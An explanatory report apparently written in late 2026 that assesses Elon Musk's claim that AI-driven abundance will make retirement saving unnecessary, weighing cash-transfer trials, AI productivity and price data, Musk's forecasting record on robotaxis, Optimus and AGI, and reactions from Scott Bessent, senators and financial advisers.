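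Musk has been linked before to a proposal to send Americans cheques, which were never sent. In February 2025, when he was leading DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign, Trump said he was considering giving Americans 20% of the savings. A plan then in circulation promised up to $5,000 per taxpaying household if DOGE saved $2 trillion. Barrington notes that the plan never became law.

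The closest American precedent for Altman's idea is the yearly dividend that Alaska has paid residents since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when the state faced a budget gap, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Residents could not count on the amount, even though the fund still existed and they still had a political claim to it.

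### Trials of unconditional cash

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman backed, ran the best-known recent American trial. From late 2020 it gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. Participants were between 21 and 40 when they joined. The larger payment raised household income by about 40% on average.

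Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group. They were also two percentage points less likely to be in the labour force, and their yearly income apart from the payments was about $1,500 lower. A later version of the paper raised these last two estimates to 3.9 points and about $2,000. On the later figure, each extra dollar from the trial reduced other income by about 18 cents. People mostly used the extra time for leisure. The reduction in work is a real loss for a country that still needs workers, but it would hardly matter if robots did the work.

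A companion paper on household finances (Bartik et al., 2024) found that recipients spent roughly $300 more a month. They put more into savings but also took on more debt, so their net worth barely changed, even though each received $36,000 over the three years. This isn't surprising, since many had urgent needs, but the payments did not build a reserve for later. Rogelberg says the money reduced stress and food insecurity. A third paper from the trial, on health, found that those gains were large in the first year and had faded by the second.

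A German trial with results published in 2025 gave 122 people living alone €1,200 a month for three years. They kept working about 40 hours a week and saved more than the comparison group. They started with higher incomes than the Americans, which may explain some of the difference from the American results.

A 40-year-old cannot judge from either result whether it is safe to stop saving. The participants knew the payments would end after three years, so they had good reason to keep their jobs and any pensions. The payments were also far below a high income, and the participants were decades from retirement.

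Another limitation is that the money came from outside. OpenResearch paid its 1,000 main recipients a total of $12 million a year, and nobody's taxes rose to fund it. The same payment to every American adult would cost 270,000 times as much. Paying 270 million people could also push up rents or lead employers to change wages, which paying a thousand people scattered over two states can't do. In rural Kenya, Egger and colleagues (2022) studied cash payments large enough to affect local prices, equal to about 15% of the area's yearly output. Prices rose by only about 0.1%. The result is encouraging for Musk, but the money was a one-off gift from abroad, and local businesses had room to produce more.

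Longer payments are rarer. Alaska's dividend has no end date, but it is small, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that it had no effect on total employment, though it increased part-time work.

Lottery prizes come closer to a universal high income. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) studied people in Massachusetts whose prizes were paid in yearly instalments over 20 years. Winners cut their earnings by about 11 cents for each dollar of prize money, and those aged 55 to 65 cut theirs by more. About halfway through the instalments, with the rest of the money still guaranteed, winners had saved about 16% of what they had received.

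## What AI has done so far to output, wages and the cost of living

By late 2026, AI had made some workers much faster and set off a huge building boom, but it had added little to American output and had not lowered living costs in old age. Musk's forecast covers the next 10 to 20 years, so these results can't refute it, but they show which parts have begun and how much would still have to change before people could retire without savings.

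### Studies of people at work

The best-known study of AI in an ordinary workplace is *Generative AI at Work* (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents at a software company. An AI assistant suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. The company introduced it to some agents before others, so the economists could compare those who had it with those who did not yet have it. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. Novices and weaker agents gained about 30%, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and their work got slightly worse. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the average gain as about 14%, the figure in an earlier version of the study, and notes that fewer agents with the assistant quit.

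Because the company introduced the assistant in stages, there is good evidence that the assistant caused the gain, at least in this company. The study did not measure wages or the company's later need for staff, so it doesn't show who benefited. Agents who resolve 15% more issues per hour can handle the same number of issues in 13% fewer hours. The company could use the saving to raise pay, lower prices, increase profits or employ fewer people. Higher profits would benefit a retired shareholder but not a laid-off agent with no savings.

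A field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, gives similar evidence. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the average customer rating of the weakest fifth of agents appears to rise from 2.18 to 2.98 with AI, while that of the best fifth falls from 4.01 to 3.85. The weakest agents also followed the AI's suggestions about twice as often as the best. But AI may not explain all of the narrowing, because agents who start with unusually low ratings tend to improve anyway, and those who start with unusually high ones tend to decline.

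Newer AI agents carry out whole tasks instead of suggesting the next sentence. Sarkar (2025), in *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking*, found that companies accepted about 39% more code changes per week after the programming tool Cursor made its agent the default. In this study, experienced programmers made better use of the AI. Accepted changes are a rough measure of output, though, because they vary greatly in size and value.

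People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown figure is out of date. But their misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much time AI saves.

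The most useful early evidence on wages comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official pay records. Workers reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, but the records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The data end in 2024, before AI agents were in common use.

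### Industrial robots from 1990 to 2007

Factory robots offer a longer record than AI of what automation does to pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Some areas had many car factories and other plants suited to robots, and others had few. They estimated each area's exposure to robots by combining its earlier mix of industries with the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. This made them less likely to blame robots for job losses with a purely local cause.

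They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers, roughly the number American industry added during the period, lowered the share of Americans with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. On a $60,000 salary, the loss would be about $250 a year. Losses in a typical exposed area, measured against an area without robots, were nearly twice these figures.

The local comparison is stronger evidence than the national estimate, which depends on a model of trade between areas. Acemoglu and Restrepo needed the model because people everywhere can buy cheaper goods from a factory that uses robots, and comparing one area with another misses that benefit.

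Output per worker can therefore rise while some workers lose pay, and the factory workers in the study received no universal high income to make up for it. But the study looked at the effect of one extra robot per thousand workers, so it can't show what would happen if robots outnumbered people, as Musk expects.

### The data centre boom

AI's largest visible effect on the American economy so far is spending on the buildings and computers that run it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts this spending at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the economy would have looked like without the boom.

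By the third quarter of 2026, data centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because American companies import most of the equipment. Statisticians count imported computers as investment, then subtract them because GDP measures only production within the country. Higher share prices also encouraged people to spend. With that effect included, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

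An earlier calculation by Furman attributed far more of GDP growth to data centres. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reports that growth in early 2025 would have been only 0.1% a year without investment in data centres and information technology. That calculation only subtracts a category of spending. The 2026 estimate also accounts for imports and the response of interest rates, so it better measures what AI has added, although it depends on one model.

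A gain of 0.6% is worth about $190 billion a year, or $700 for each American adult. It took more than two years to build up, whereas Musk's forecast requires growth of about 26% every year. The gain comes from demand, as companies buy machines and shareholders spend more. Abundance would have to come from what the machines produce, which Furman's simulation leaves out.

Some people who saved have already gained from the AI boom. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. A worker with an ordinary index fund in a 401(k) owned a little of all seven. Someone who had stopped saving in 2022 because AI was coming would have missed much of that gain, though share prices could still fall.

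Financial markets have reacted strongly to news about AI, but figures for output and jobs show few signs of a broad transformation, according to a July note from the Federal Reserve (2026). This gap alone doesn't show whether investors are predicting the future correctly or paying too much for it.

### Productivity

If AI is beginning to produce abundance, output per hour should rise. In the United States, it has grown by about 2.8% a year since 2023, according to Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*, which cites Furman. But Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI, and that AI's effect is still small.

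Output per hour can rise just because workers get more equipment, so economists also estimate growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by increases in labour and capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version that also removes the effect of using existing workers and machines more intensively. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that this measure grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, compared with about 2.5% for output per hour. One year of such data is noisy, but it does not support the claim that a technological boom is under way.

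Furman is more hopeful. In July he told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He thinks that perhaps 10% of companies have learned to use it well, that most have not used it on a large scale, and that some are less productive for now because they are paying staff to work out what to do with it. Even if the models stopped improving, he said, companies would still have much more to gain from existing ones.

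He expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Over 20 years, growth of 2.5% would raise output per hour by 64%, compared with 35% at 1.5%, which would make pensions considerably easier to pay for. If Musk's forecast held for 20 years, the economy would become a hundred times as large.

Small effects today do not rule out large ones soon. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to annual growth in 2026 and its contribution doubled every year, it would add only 0.8 points in 2029 but more than 25 in 2034. There is no evidence in the data that the contribution is doubling, and shortages of energy or factory space could slow it down. But a saver in 2026 would see much the same figures whether or not such rapid growth was coming.

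### Business use, profits and jobs

Estimates of how many companies use AI differ widely. About 18% of American businesses used it at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data reported in Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the share had reached a quarter. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which 69% said their businesses used AI. The Census figure covers businesses of every size, most of them small, while surveys of executives tend to reach larger firms. A company can also answer yes when only a few employees use a chatbot.

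Using AI has not yet done much for most companies' results. More than 80% of firms in the four-country survey reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than in its 2025 survey.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that American executives report productivity gains and expect larger ones, but that measured gains are smaller than executives perceive. The gains seem to come mostly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. This matters for Musk's claim about prices because a company that uses AI to improve its product may have no reason to charge less for it.

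There is little sign so far of the mass unemployment that Musk's federal cheques are meant to address. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no connection between how exposed jobs were to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. Particle.news reports that the Lab's data up to March 2026 still showed no statistically significant fall in jobs in the most exposed sectors. American technology companies announced 81,747 layoffs in the first quarter of 2026 and blamed AI for nearly half, but some analysts think AI is a convenient excuse. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that these companies had hired too many people during and after the pandemic.

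Comparisons of this kind could miss an effect that is small, recent or confined to a few groups. Carollo and colleagues find some evidence of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Young workers who struggle to find a first job also start saving later, so AI could make it harder for them to save for retirement, even if it eventually makes saving unnecessary.

### The price of AI and the cost of living

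AI itself is rapidly becoming cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Estimates vary with the test and the level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

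These figures compare the price of the same ability at different times. Customers' bills may not fall, because customers often switch to newer models or use AI more. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres has recently pushed up the price of memory chips and other equipment, and that software has also become more expensive, perhaps because sellers have added AI features. Together, these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation. Musk expects AI to cause deflation, but its first measurable effect on American prices has been to raise them.

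Cheap AI would also have little direct effect on a household budget. Computers, software, phones and internet access make up about 1.7% of the spending in the US consumer price index. If all of them became free, a rise of less than 5% in housing costs would cancel the saving.

The table compares November 2025 prices from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2025) with October 2026 prices from its *Consumer Price Index* (2026). It covers 11 months because a government shutdown prevented the agency from collecting prices in October 2025. The shares are for urban consumers of all ages, and older households usually spend a larger share on health care.

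| Item | Share of spending | Price change over 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | +4.1% |
| Housing (rent and its equivalent for owners) | 35.2% | +3.4% |
| Food at home | 8.2% | +2.8% |
| Hospital services | 2.2% | +5.7% |
| Doctors' services | 1.6% | +2.5% |
| Medicines and medical supplies | 1.4% | −2.9% |
| Energy | 7.6% | +21.6% |

Energy prices distort the total price rise. Petrol cost 37% more in October 2026 than a year earlier, and CBS News' *September CPI report shows inflation accelerated to 3.7% as energy costs soared* (2026) attributes September's high inflation mainly to energy. Without food and energy, prices rose by 2.9% over the 11 months. The shutdown probably also made measured housing costs too low in November 2025, so part of their later rise is a correction.

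Medicines are the only item in the table that became cheaper, but AI is an unlikely cause. Medicare's first negotiated drug prices took effect in January 2026, and a drug that AI helped discover would normally need years of trials before going on sale.

Prices for personal care also rose between July and October 2026, by 1.4% for nursing homes and adult day services and by 0.8% for home health care. Three months is too short to establish a trend, but there are reasons to expect care to stay expensive even if AI is cheap. If a nursing home spent 15% of its budget on office work and 60% on carers' wages, AI that did all the office work for free could lower its fees by 15%. But if AI also made other employers more productive and they raised pay, the home would have to raise its own to keep its carers, and a 25% rise in their wages would cancel the saving.

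Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why live performances and other labour-intensive services keep getting more expensive as the rest of the economy becomes more productive. A robot that could provide the care, as Musk imagined at Davos, would remove the problem.

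## How far the forecasts behind the claim can be trusted

Musk's advice to savers rests on three forecasts: AI will exceed human ability, robots will do most physical work, and the gains will reach everyone. He has often given dates for the first, has given a range of dates for the second, and has said little about when the third will happen. The last column of the table suggests how a saver could tell that each had come true.

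| Forecast | Musk's date | What would count as coming true |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human ability | General intelligence in 2026, more than all people combined by about 2030 | AI does any computer-based job as well as the best people, without help |
| Robots do most physical work | Work optional between about 2035 and 2045 | Robots do over half the physical work that people are now paid for, including building and care |
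| The gains reach everyone | No date for a universal high income, but money won't matter in 2036 | A 70-year-old with no savings can comfortably afford a home, food and care |

### Musk's record on dates

In the largest count of Musk's forecasts, The New York Times searched more than 69,000 of his posts and public comments from the past 15 years and found 602 business goals with dates. NDTV reports that he met about 19% of them on time, while 35% came late or never. Another 33% were impossible to verify, and 13% were not yet due. Of the goals with a known outcome, he met just over a third on time.

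He also became less punctual. He met nearly three-quarters of the goals he announced in 2015, but fewer than half of those from 2020. For SpaceX, The Daily Beast reports that about 32% of roughly 150 goals were met within a year of the target date. That is a looser test than being on time, so the figure doesn't show that he is more reliable about rockets.

Musk wrote in 2024 that he generally aims for the date he has a 50% chance of meeting, so he expects to miss many of his dates. He said the same in early 2026, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future*, Greenberg and M. checked his record on 43 predictions whose deadlines had passed and found that only seven (16%) had come true on time.

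If each prediction had an independent 50% chance of coming true, a score as low as 16% would turn up about once in 220,000 tries. The true odds are less extreme because many of the predictions concern the same few projects, so one delay can cause several misses. Greenberg and M. also concede that journalists may write more about Musk's failures, which makes them easier to find. Even so, bad luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap between 16% and 50%.

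Hudson Labs' (2026) list of his predictions about Tesla gives a similar result. Of the 44 predictions from February 2019 to January 2022 with a known outcome, eight (18%) came true on time. The successes were substantial. Tesla's Shanghai factory was making cars in volume by the end of 2019, as he had predicted. Model Y production began months before his deadline, and Tesla's deliveries grew by 87% in 2021, after he had promised growth of more than 50%. He also said in 2021 that Tesla would probably have a humanoid robot prototype the next year, and it did.

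Hudson Labs grades Musk's predictions strictly. It counts his forecast of more than 500,000 Tesla deliveries in 2020 as a failure because the company fell 450 short. In other cases, Musk's companies delivered late. Tesla's Berlin factory opened in March 2022 instead of 2021, and its Cybertruck pickup arrived in November 2023, two years late and at a starting price of $60,990 instead of $39,900. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, which Musk had planned to launch in 2013, first flew in 2018 and has worked well since.

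Musk often predicts correctly that something can be built but gets the date wrong. His forecasts about factories and new car models usually came true within a year or two of the date he gave. His forecasts about self-driving cars were much less accurate, and they are a closer comparison for the retirement claim, which also depends on machines working unsupervised in the physical world.

### Robotaxis

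In April 2019 Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla gave its first paid robotaxi rides in June 2025, in Austin, with about ten cars and an employee in the front seat of each to monitor safety.

The service has since grown quickly. On 2 December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* puts the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, mostly in Texas and Florida, but notes that Tesla did not say whether the 10 million miles include supervised driving. They probably do, since the company had recorded only about 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had passed 200 million autonomous miles by August.

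Some comparisons make Tesla look stronger than it is. In November, Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, but IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) points out that a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. In October, Musk declared victory after Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week. Nationally, Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

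Six years after the deadline, Tesla has a little over 0.1% of the robotaxis Musk promised. Reaching a million robotaxis is now one of the targets he has to meet to earn the full $1 trillion pay package that shareholders approved in 2025. Tesla does carry passengers without a driver, so people who said in 2019 that it never would were wrong. For retirement planning, though, robotaxis would have to be widespread to matter, because only then would they change what most people pay for transport.

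### Optimus

Musk's forecast about physical work depends heavily on Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. In March 2025 he told Tesla staff that he hoped to build about 5,000 that year and 50,000 in 2026. Tesla made a few dozen a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August, according to a report by The Information that Lambert (2026) summarises in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. Managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Even if Tesla reaches that rate, it will probably make fewer than 20,000 in 2026.

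Most of these robots don't do useful work yet. Tesla uses them mainly for testing, training and collecting data. Those in its factories perform specific programmed tasks in supervised areas.

At Davos in January, Musk expected to sell robots to the public by the end of 2027. By October, he expected the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027, for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the robot's hands, durability and AI still needed work. Fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and unlike human skin they don't heal. Musk also said Tesla had to make sure the robot would not wear out after a month.

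Outsiders can't easily check Musk's progress. Tesla's third-quarter report gave no figures for Optimus production, orders or revenue and left Optimus capacity blank, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). In early December Musk repeated that Tesla would build useful robots at scale by late 2027, but Hale (2026) notes in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that he did not say how many.

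Musk told Ron Baron that 20 to 30 million robots could match the output of everyone working in the United States. At 500 a week, Tesla would take about 960 years to build 25 million. At 20,000 a week, the planned capacity of its first production line, it would take 24 years. But if output started at 25,000 a year and doubled every year, Tesla would build about 26 million in ten years.

Tesla's car business once grew almost that fast, from about 2,650 Model S deliveries in 2012 to 1.31 million cars in 2022, so Musk's timetable for robots is possible. But it requires a decade of doubling without a serious interruption. It also requires robots that last for years and can do most jobs, which Tesla has not yet shown it can make.

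### AI smarter than any human

Musk has also predicted advances in AI too early. In 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In an April 2024 interview quoted by Quartz, he said that AI "smarter than the smartest human" would probably arrive the next year, or within two years.

That deadline passed in April 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) had just released *ARC-AGI-3*, a reasoning test in which people could solve every environment but the leading AI models scored under 1%. An AI that fails puzzles ordinary people can solve is not smarter than the smartest human in any general sense.

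The models then improved very quickly. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the test's standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). On 4 December, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

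AI can now do some mathematics that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to do. Musk's 2024 forecast missed its date but may turn out to be only a year or two early, a much better result than his robotaxi forecast.

Musk made a more demanding forecast on Patel's podcast, saying that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to do anything a person can do with a computer. Mowshowitz pointed out that such an AI could also steer a robot by remote control, as if playing a video game. By that standard the forecast is behind schedule, because Musk named AI as one of the problems Tesla still has to solve in its Optimus robot.

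His date for AI surpassing all people combined has moved too. In March 2024 he expected it by 2029. On Moonshots he said 2030, at Davos 2030 or 2031, and on Patel's podcast "maybe in five or six years", which means 2031 or 2032. In July he again said roughly five years. His forecast has stayed about five years ahead for more than two years, although it has moved much less than his dates for self-driving cars did.

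### What other forecasters expect

Some of the best-known people in AI expect human-level systems nearly as soon as Musk does. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

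Musk and Legg both have a commercial interest in AI, but Legg's record on this question is unusually steady. In 2011, when most researchers thought human-level AI was much further off, he gave 2028 as his average estimate. His agreement with Musk is better evidence for the first forecast than anything in Musk's own record.

AI researchers as a group were less certain when Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of the full automation of every occupation only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording. The survey dates from 2023, and many respondents would probably give earlier dates now.

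Economists expect much less growth than Musk, even when asked to assume that AI will advance rapidly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists who made that assumption expected the US economy to grow 3% to 4% a year in the late 2040s. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to about 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own about four-fifths of all wealth.

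Growth of 3.5% a year would double the economy in 20 years, whereas Musk's forecast implies a hundredfold rise. Economists could be wrong about this, since their data include nothing like an AI that outperforms people at most tasks. But their answers show that someone can accept fast progress in AI and still expect people to need pensions.

University of Pennsylvania economist Ioana Marinescu agrees with Musk that work is heading towards full automation but doubts his timetable. She told Rogelberg that AI is progressing rapidly but robots remain expensive and highly specialised. People have been improving machines since the Industrial Revolution, and she expects each further improvement to be harder. Companies have also been slower than expected to adopt AI.

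In a 2025 working paper for the Brookings Institution, Marinescu and Konrad Kording explain why physical work could hold the whole economy back. They treat thinking and physical work as complements, so having more of one is of limited use without more of the other. A simple formula of this kind is:

Y = 2 ÷ (1/I + 1/P)

Y is output, I is the amount of thinking done by people and AI, and P is the amount of physical work done by people and machines. If I and P both start at 1, so does Y. If P stays at 1, ten times as much thinking raises output to only 1.82, and no amount can raise it above 2. For output to grow tenfold, physical work would have to grow at least fivefold.

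The numbers are only illustrative, and better AI could also raise P by speeding up the design of robots and factories. Marinescu spoke to Rogelberg in November 2025, before most of the progress described above, so her remarks about adoption may already be dated. Tesla's trouble with its robots' hands and durability supports what she said about robots.

### From capable AI to household income

Even if AI surpasses everyone in 2030, as Musk predicts, a retired person's income that year would still come from Social Security, savings and perhaps family, because AI's ability does not change those sources. To live on the gains from AI instead, they would need a payment approved by politicians, a stake in the companies that own the machines, or a large fall in the price of housing and care.

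Samuel Solomon, a labour economist at Temple University, told Rogelberg that AI has already created a great deal of wealth and that the question is whether everyone will benefit. The economists in the 2026 survey seem to doubt that everyone will, since they expected rapid progress to leave even more wealth with the richest tenth.

Musk's record is also less useful here because most of his dated forecasts concern companies he runs, where he can move engineers, spend billions and work through the night to meet a deadline. He does not have that control over Congress, and his time at DOGE, one of the few tests of his influence over government payments, produced no cheques for taxpayers.

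A saver can put rough numbers on the three forecasts. Someone might be 90% sure that AI will exceed human ability before they retire. If it does, they might give a 60% chance that robots will do most physical work by then, and if that also happens, a 50% chance that everyone will share the gains. Multiplying these gives 27%, far below the 72% at which saving stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. Becoming certain about AI would raise the result only to 30%. So although the year's results in mathematics are a good reason to take Musk's first forecast seriously, they should have only a small effect on how much this person saves.

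### What a ten-year delay would mean at 30, 45 and 60

On Moonshots, Musk said that retirement savings would stop mattering in 10 or 20 years (about 2036 or 2046). An error of ten years would not be unusual for him, since the Cybertruck took four years instead of two, and the first robotaxi rides came after six years instead of less than two. If his 20-year estimate doubled, as the Cybertruck's timeline did, savings would stop mattering around 2066.

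The table shows how many years of retirement people would have to pay for before abundance arrived, if they stopped work at 65.

| Age in 2026 | Turns 65 in | Abundance in 2036 | Abundance in 2046 | Abundance in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2061 | 0 years | 0 years | 0 years |
| 45 | 2046 | 0 years | 0 years | 10 years |
| 60 | 2031 | 5 years | 15 years | 25 years |

The 60-year-old needs savings even if Musk's earliest date is right. To spend $15,000 a year on top of Social Security, they would need about $65,000 at age 65 for the money to last until 2036, assuming it earns 5% a year after inflation. They would need about $156,000 for it to last until 2046, and about $211,000 until 2056. If they stopped contributing now, they would miss only a few years of saving. The greater danger is that they take Musk's advice as a reason to spend what they already have.

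A delay makes the most difference to the 45-year-old, who needs nothing if abundance arrives in 2046 but needs about $116,000 at 65 to pay for the same extra spending if it arrives in 2056. Saving that much would take $3,500 a year starting now, or $9,200 a year if they waited until 55 to see how the forecast was going.

The 30-year-old could get through a ten-year delay without retirement savings if they kept working until abundance arrived, but they couldn't know whether it was late or not coming at all. Saving $3,000 a year from age 30 would give them about $271,000 at 65. If they started at 50, after Musk's later date had passed, they would have to save about $12,600 a year to reach the same amount. If they waited another ten years and started at 60, they would have to save $49,000 a year, which few people could manage.

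## How officials, financial advisers and savers responded

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he agreed with Musk's prediction but expected it to happen later than Musk does. On 27 July 2026, the Fox News host Sean Hannity asked him whether he believed wealth from AI would make ordinary retirement savings unnecessary. "I do, but I think I would change the timeline," Bessent replied, according to Raw Story. He called Musk "normally early" and said the country was building an economy "that we can't even imagine".

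### What Bessent agreed to

Raw Story's headline left out Bessent's reservation about timing, which savers would need in order to act on his answer. He did not say how much later than Musk he expects abundance to arrive. If he meant 30 years after the later of Musk's two dates, it would arrive around 2076, when today's 30-year-olds will be 80, and nearly everyone now at work would need savings. Raw Story also paraphrased Hannity's question instead of quoting it, so Bessent may have been agreeing more with the general forecast of abundance than with the advice about saving.

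Bessent added that a quarter of the jobs in 2026 did not exist in 2000. This fits a different forecast from Musk's, one in which people move into new kinds of work and still have to save for old age. On another Fox News programme, Bessent had earlier disagreed with Musk's claim that work might become optional. "I think there's always going to be work," he said, according to Stocktwits' *Bessent Disagrees With Musk’s ‘Optional Work’ Future*.

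Growth could help retired people by making the public pension more secure, and Bessent is counting on that. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *10,000 Boomers a day, $39 trillion in debt, and no benefit cuts* that Bessent promised in June that older people would neither pay more tax nor receive lower benefits. But Raw Story cites an estimate from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits, that a benefit cut of roughly the size projected for 2032 would cost the average retired person about $500 a month. The Social Security Trustees partly blamed the worsening outlook on the 2025 tax law that also created the Trump accounts.

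Bessent has promoted those accounts before and since the Hannity interview. In July 2025 he suggested that they could eventually become a way for Americans to save for retirement, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2026, about two months after telling Hannity that he agreed with Musk, he compared them to the GI Bill, the law that paid for veterans' education after the Second World War. *Bessent compares Trump Accounts to the GI Bill* (Brown, 2026) reports that the Treasury had by then automatically opened accounts for more than 60 million children. In an undated interview, he said his first advice to all parents would be to sign their children up (Grabien's *Sec. Bessent*).

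Children can use the money for things other than retirement, so this doesn't strictly contradict what he told Hannity. But it is better evidence of government policy than a remark on television. Earlier in July, Musk had said that the Treasury should send people cheques. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, did not commit it to doing so in his reported answer. He does not appear to have clarified or withdrawn his remark to Hannity.

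### Senators and Sam Altman

Congress would have to authorise a universal high income, so senators' opinions matter even if they know little about AI. Four days after the interview, Raw Story published *'Delusional': Elon Musk's latest vow bashed as pie in the sky* (2026). Its reporter at the Capitol could not find one senator who shared the prediction. Three of Bessent's fellow Republicans declined to support it. John Boozman of Arkansas said he had no idea what Musk and Bessent were talking about. Josh Hawley of Missouri said, "I'd just be satisfied if it didn't take all the jobs." Pete Ricketts of Nebraska recommended "that Americans still plan for retirement" and use their retirement accounts to do so.

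These were quick replies to a reporter, one given in a lift, and Ricketts had not seen the details of the claim. They suggest that a payment large enough to replace savings had little support in the Senate in the summer of 2026, but they don't show whether the forecast is right. Hawley's own proposal, made with the Democrat Mark Warner, was a bill to collect better information on the jobs that AI creates and destroys.

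Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was at the Capitol to meet senators, told the same reporter, "I don't think that's right." His disagreement carries some weight because he has often predicted abundance and would profit from it. But he is also Musk's business rival, and Raw Story quotes no reason for his view.

### The advisers

In January, Business Insider asked seven specialists in personal finance and AI about Musk's podcast remark. All seven said people should keep paying into their 401(k)s. The publication later quoted two of them again, Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College's Center for Retirement Research and John Nosta, an innovation theorist who founded the consultancy NostaLab.

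Sanzenbacher objected mainly because he doubted that abundance would arrive as soon as Musk expects, and he called the remark "especially dangerous" because Social Security will probably pay less in the coming years, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk said retirement savings 'won't matter' in 20 years*.

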